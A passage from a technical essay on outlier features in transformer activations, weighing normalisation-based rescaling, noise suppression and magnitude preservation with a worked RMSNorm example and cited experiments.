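If the protected block performed comparably at a learning rate of 0.0043, rescaling through normalisation would be unnecessary even under demanding conditions. If it fell behind only at high learning rates, outliers would seem to help with fast training. Until someone runs that comparison, the matching results from He and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues are enough to reject the claim that every transformer needs this kind of rescaling, but not to rule out that the ordinary design benefits from it.

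In *突出次元の特性および発生要因に関する考察*, a small Japanese conference paper without peer review, 藤原 and 新納 (2026) trained GPT-2 with extra attention keys and values to prevent massive activations. Outlier features appeared after about 3,000 steps, but were absent when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with DynamicTanh. They describe the two models' performance as similar. However, they compared the models at steps where the training losses were about equal, which hides any difference in how long each model took to reach that loss. The study supports the link between normalisation and outlier features but can't show whether removing them slows training or worsens performance.

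### Rescaling is not the same as noise suppression

Outlier-driven rescaling is the effect an outlier has on the other values, and noise suppression is a conjecture about why that effect helps. Qiu and colleagues leave the reason open, and their experiments would give the same results if rescaling helped for some other reason.

Outliers may instead preserve information about size. Cai, Zhu and colleagues point out in *SeeDNorm* that RMSNorm discards the size of its input, and they propose a normalisation layer whose scale depends on the input. An outlier of fixed size could partly preserve this information. For example, in the vector with one coordinate at 100 and 1,023 at 1, the ordinary coordinates become 0.30 after RMSNorm. If they double to 2 and the outlier stays at 100, they become 0.54. Without the outlier, they would be 1 in both cases, and the next block would receive the same input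 for both vectors.

When a few large coordinates determine the divisor in normalisation, changes in the other coordinates pass through almost in proportion, while the large ones barely change. 藤原 and 新納 think outlier features may form because this response is useful. If so, an outlier would preserve differences between weak signals, including any noise among them.

GatedNorm's behaviour doesn't point to noise suppression either. Its gates tend to shrink the largest coordinates most, whereas interference between overlapping features would usually produce many small errors. This evidence is only indirect because features rarely line up with single coordinates. A better test would estimate the interference on each token and check whether the outlier grows, or the gate closes, as interference increases.
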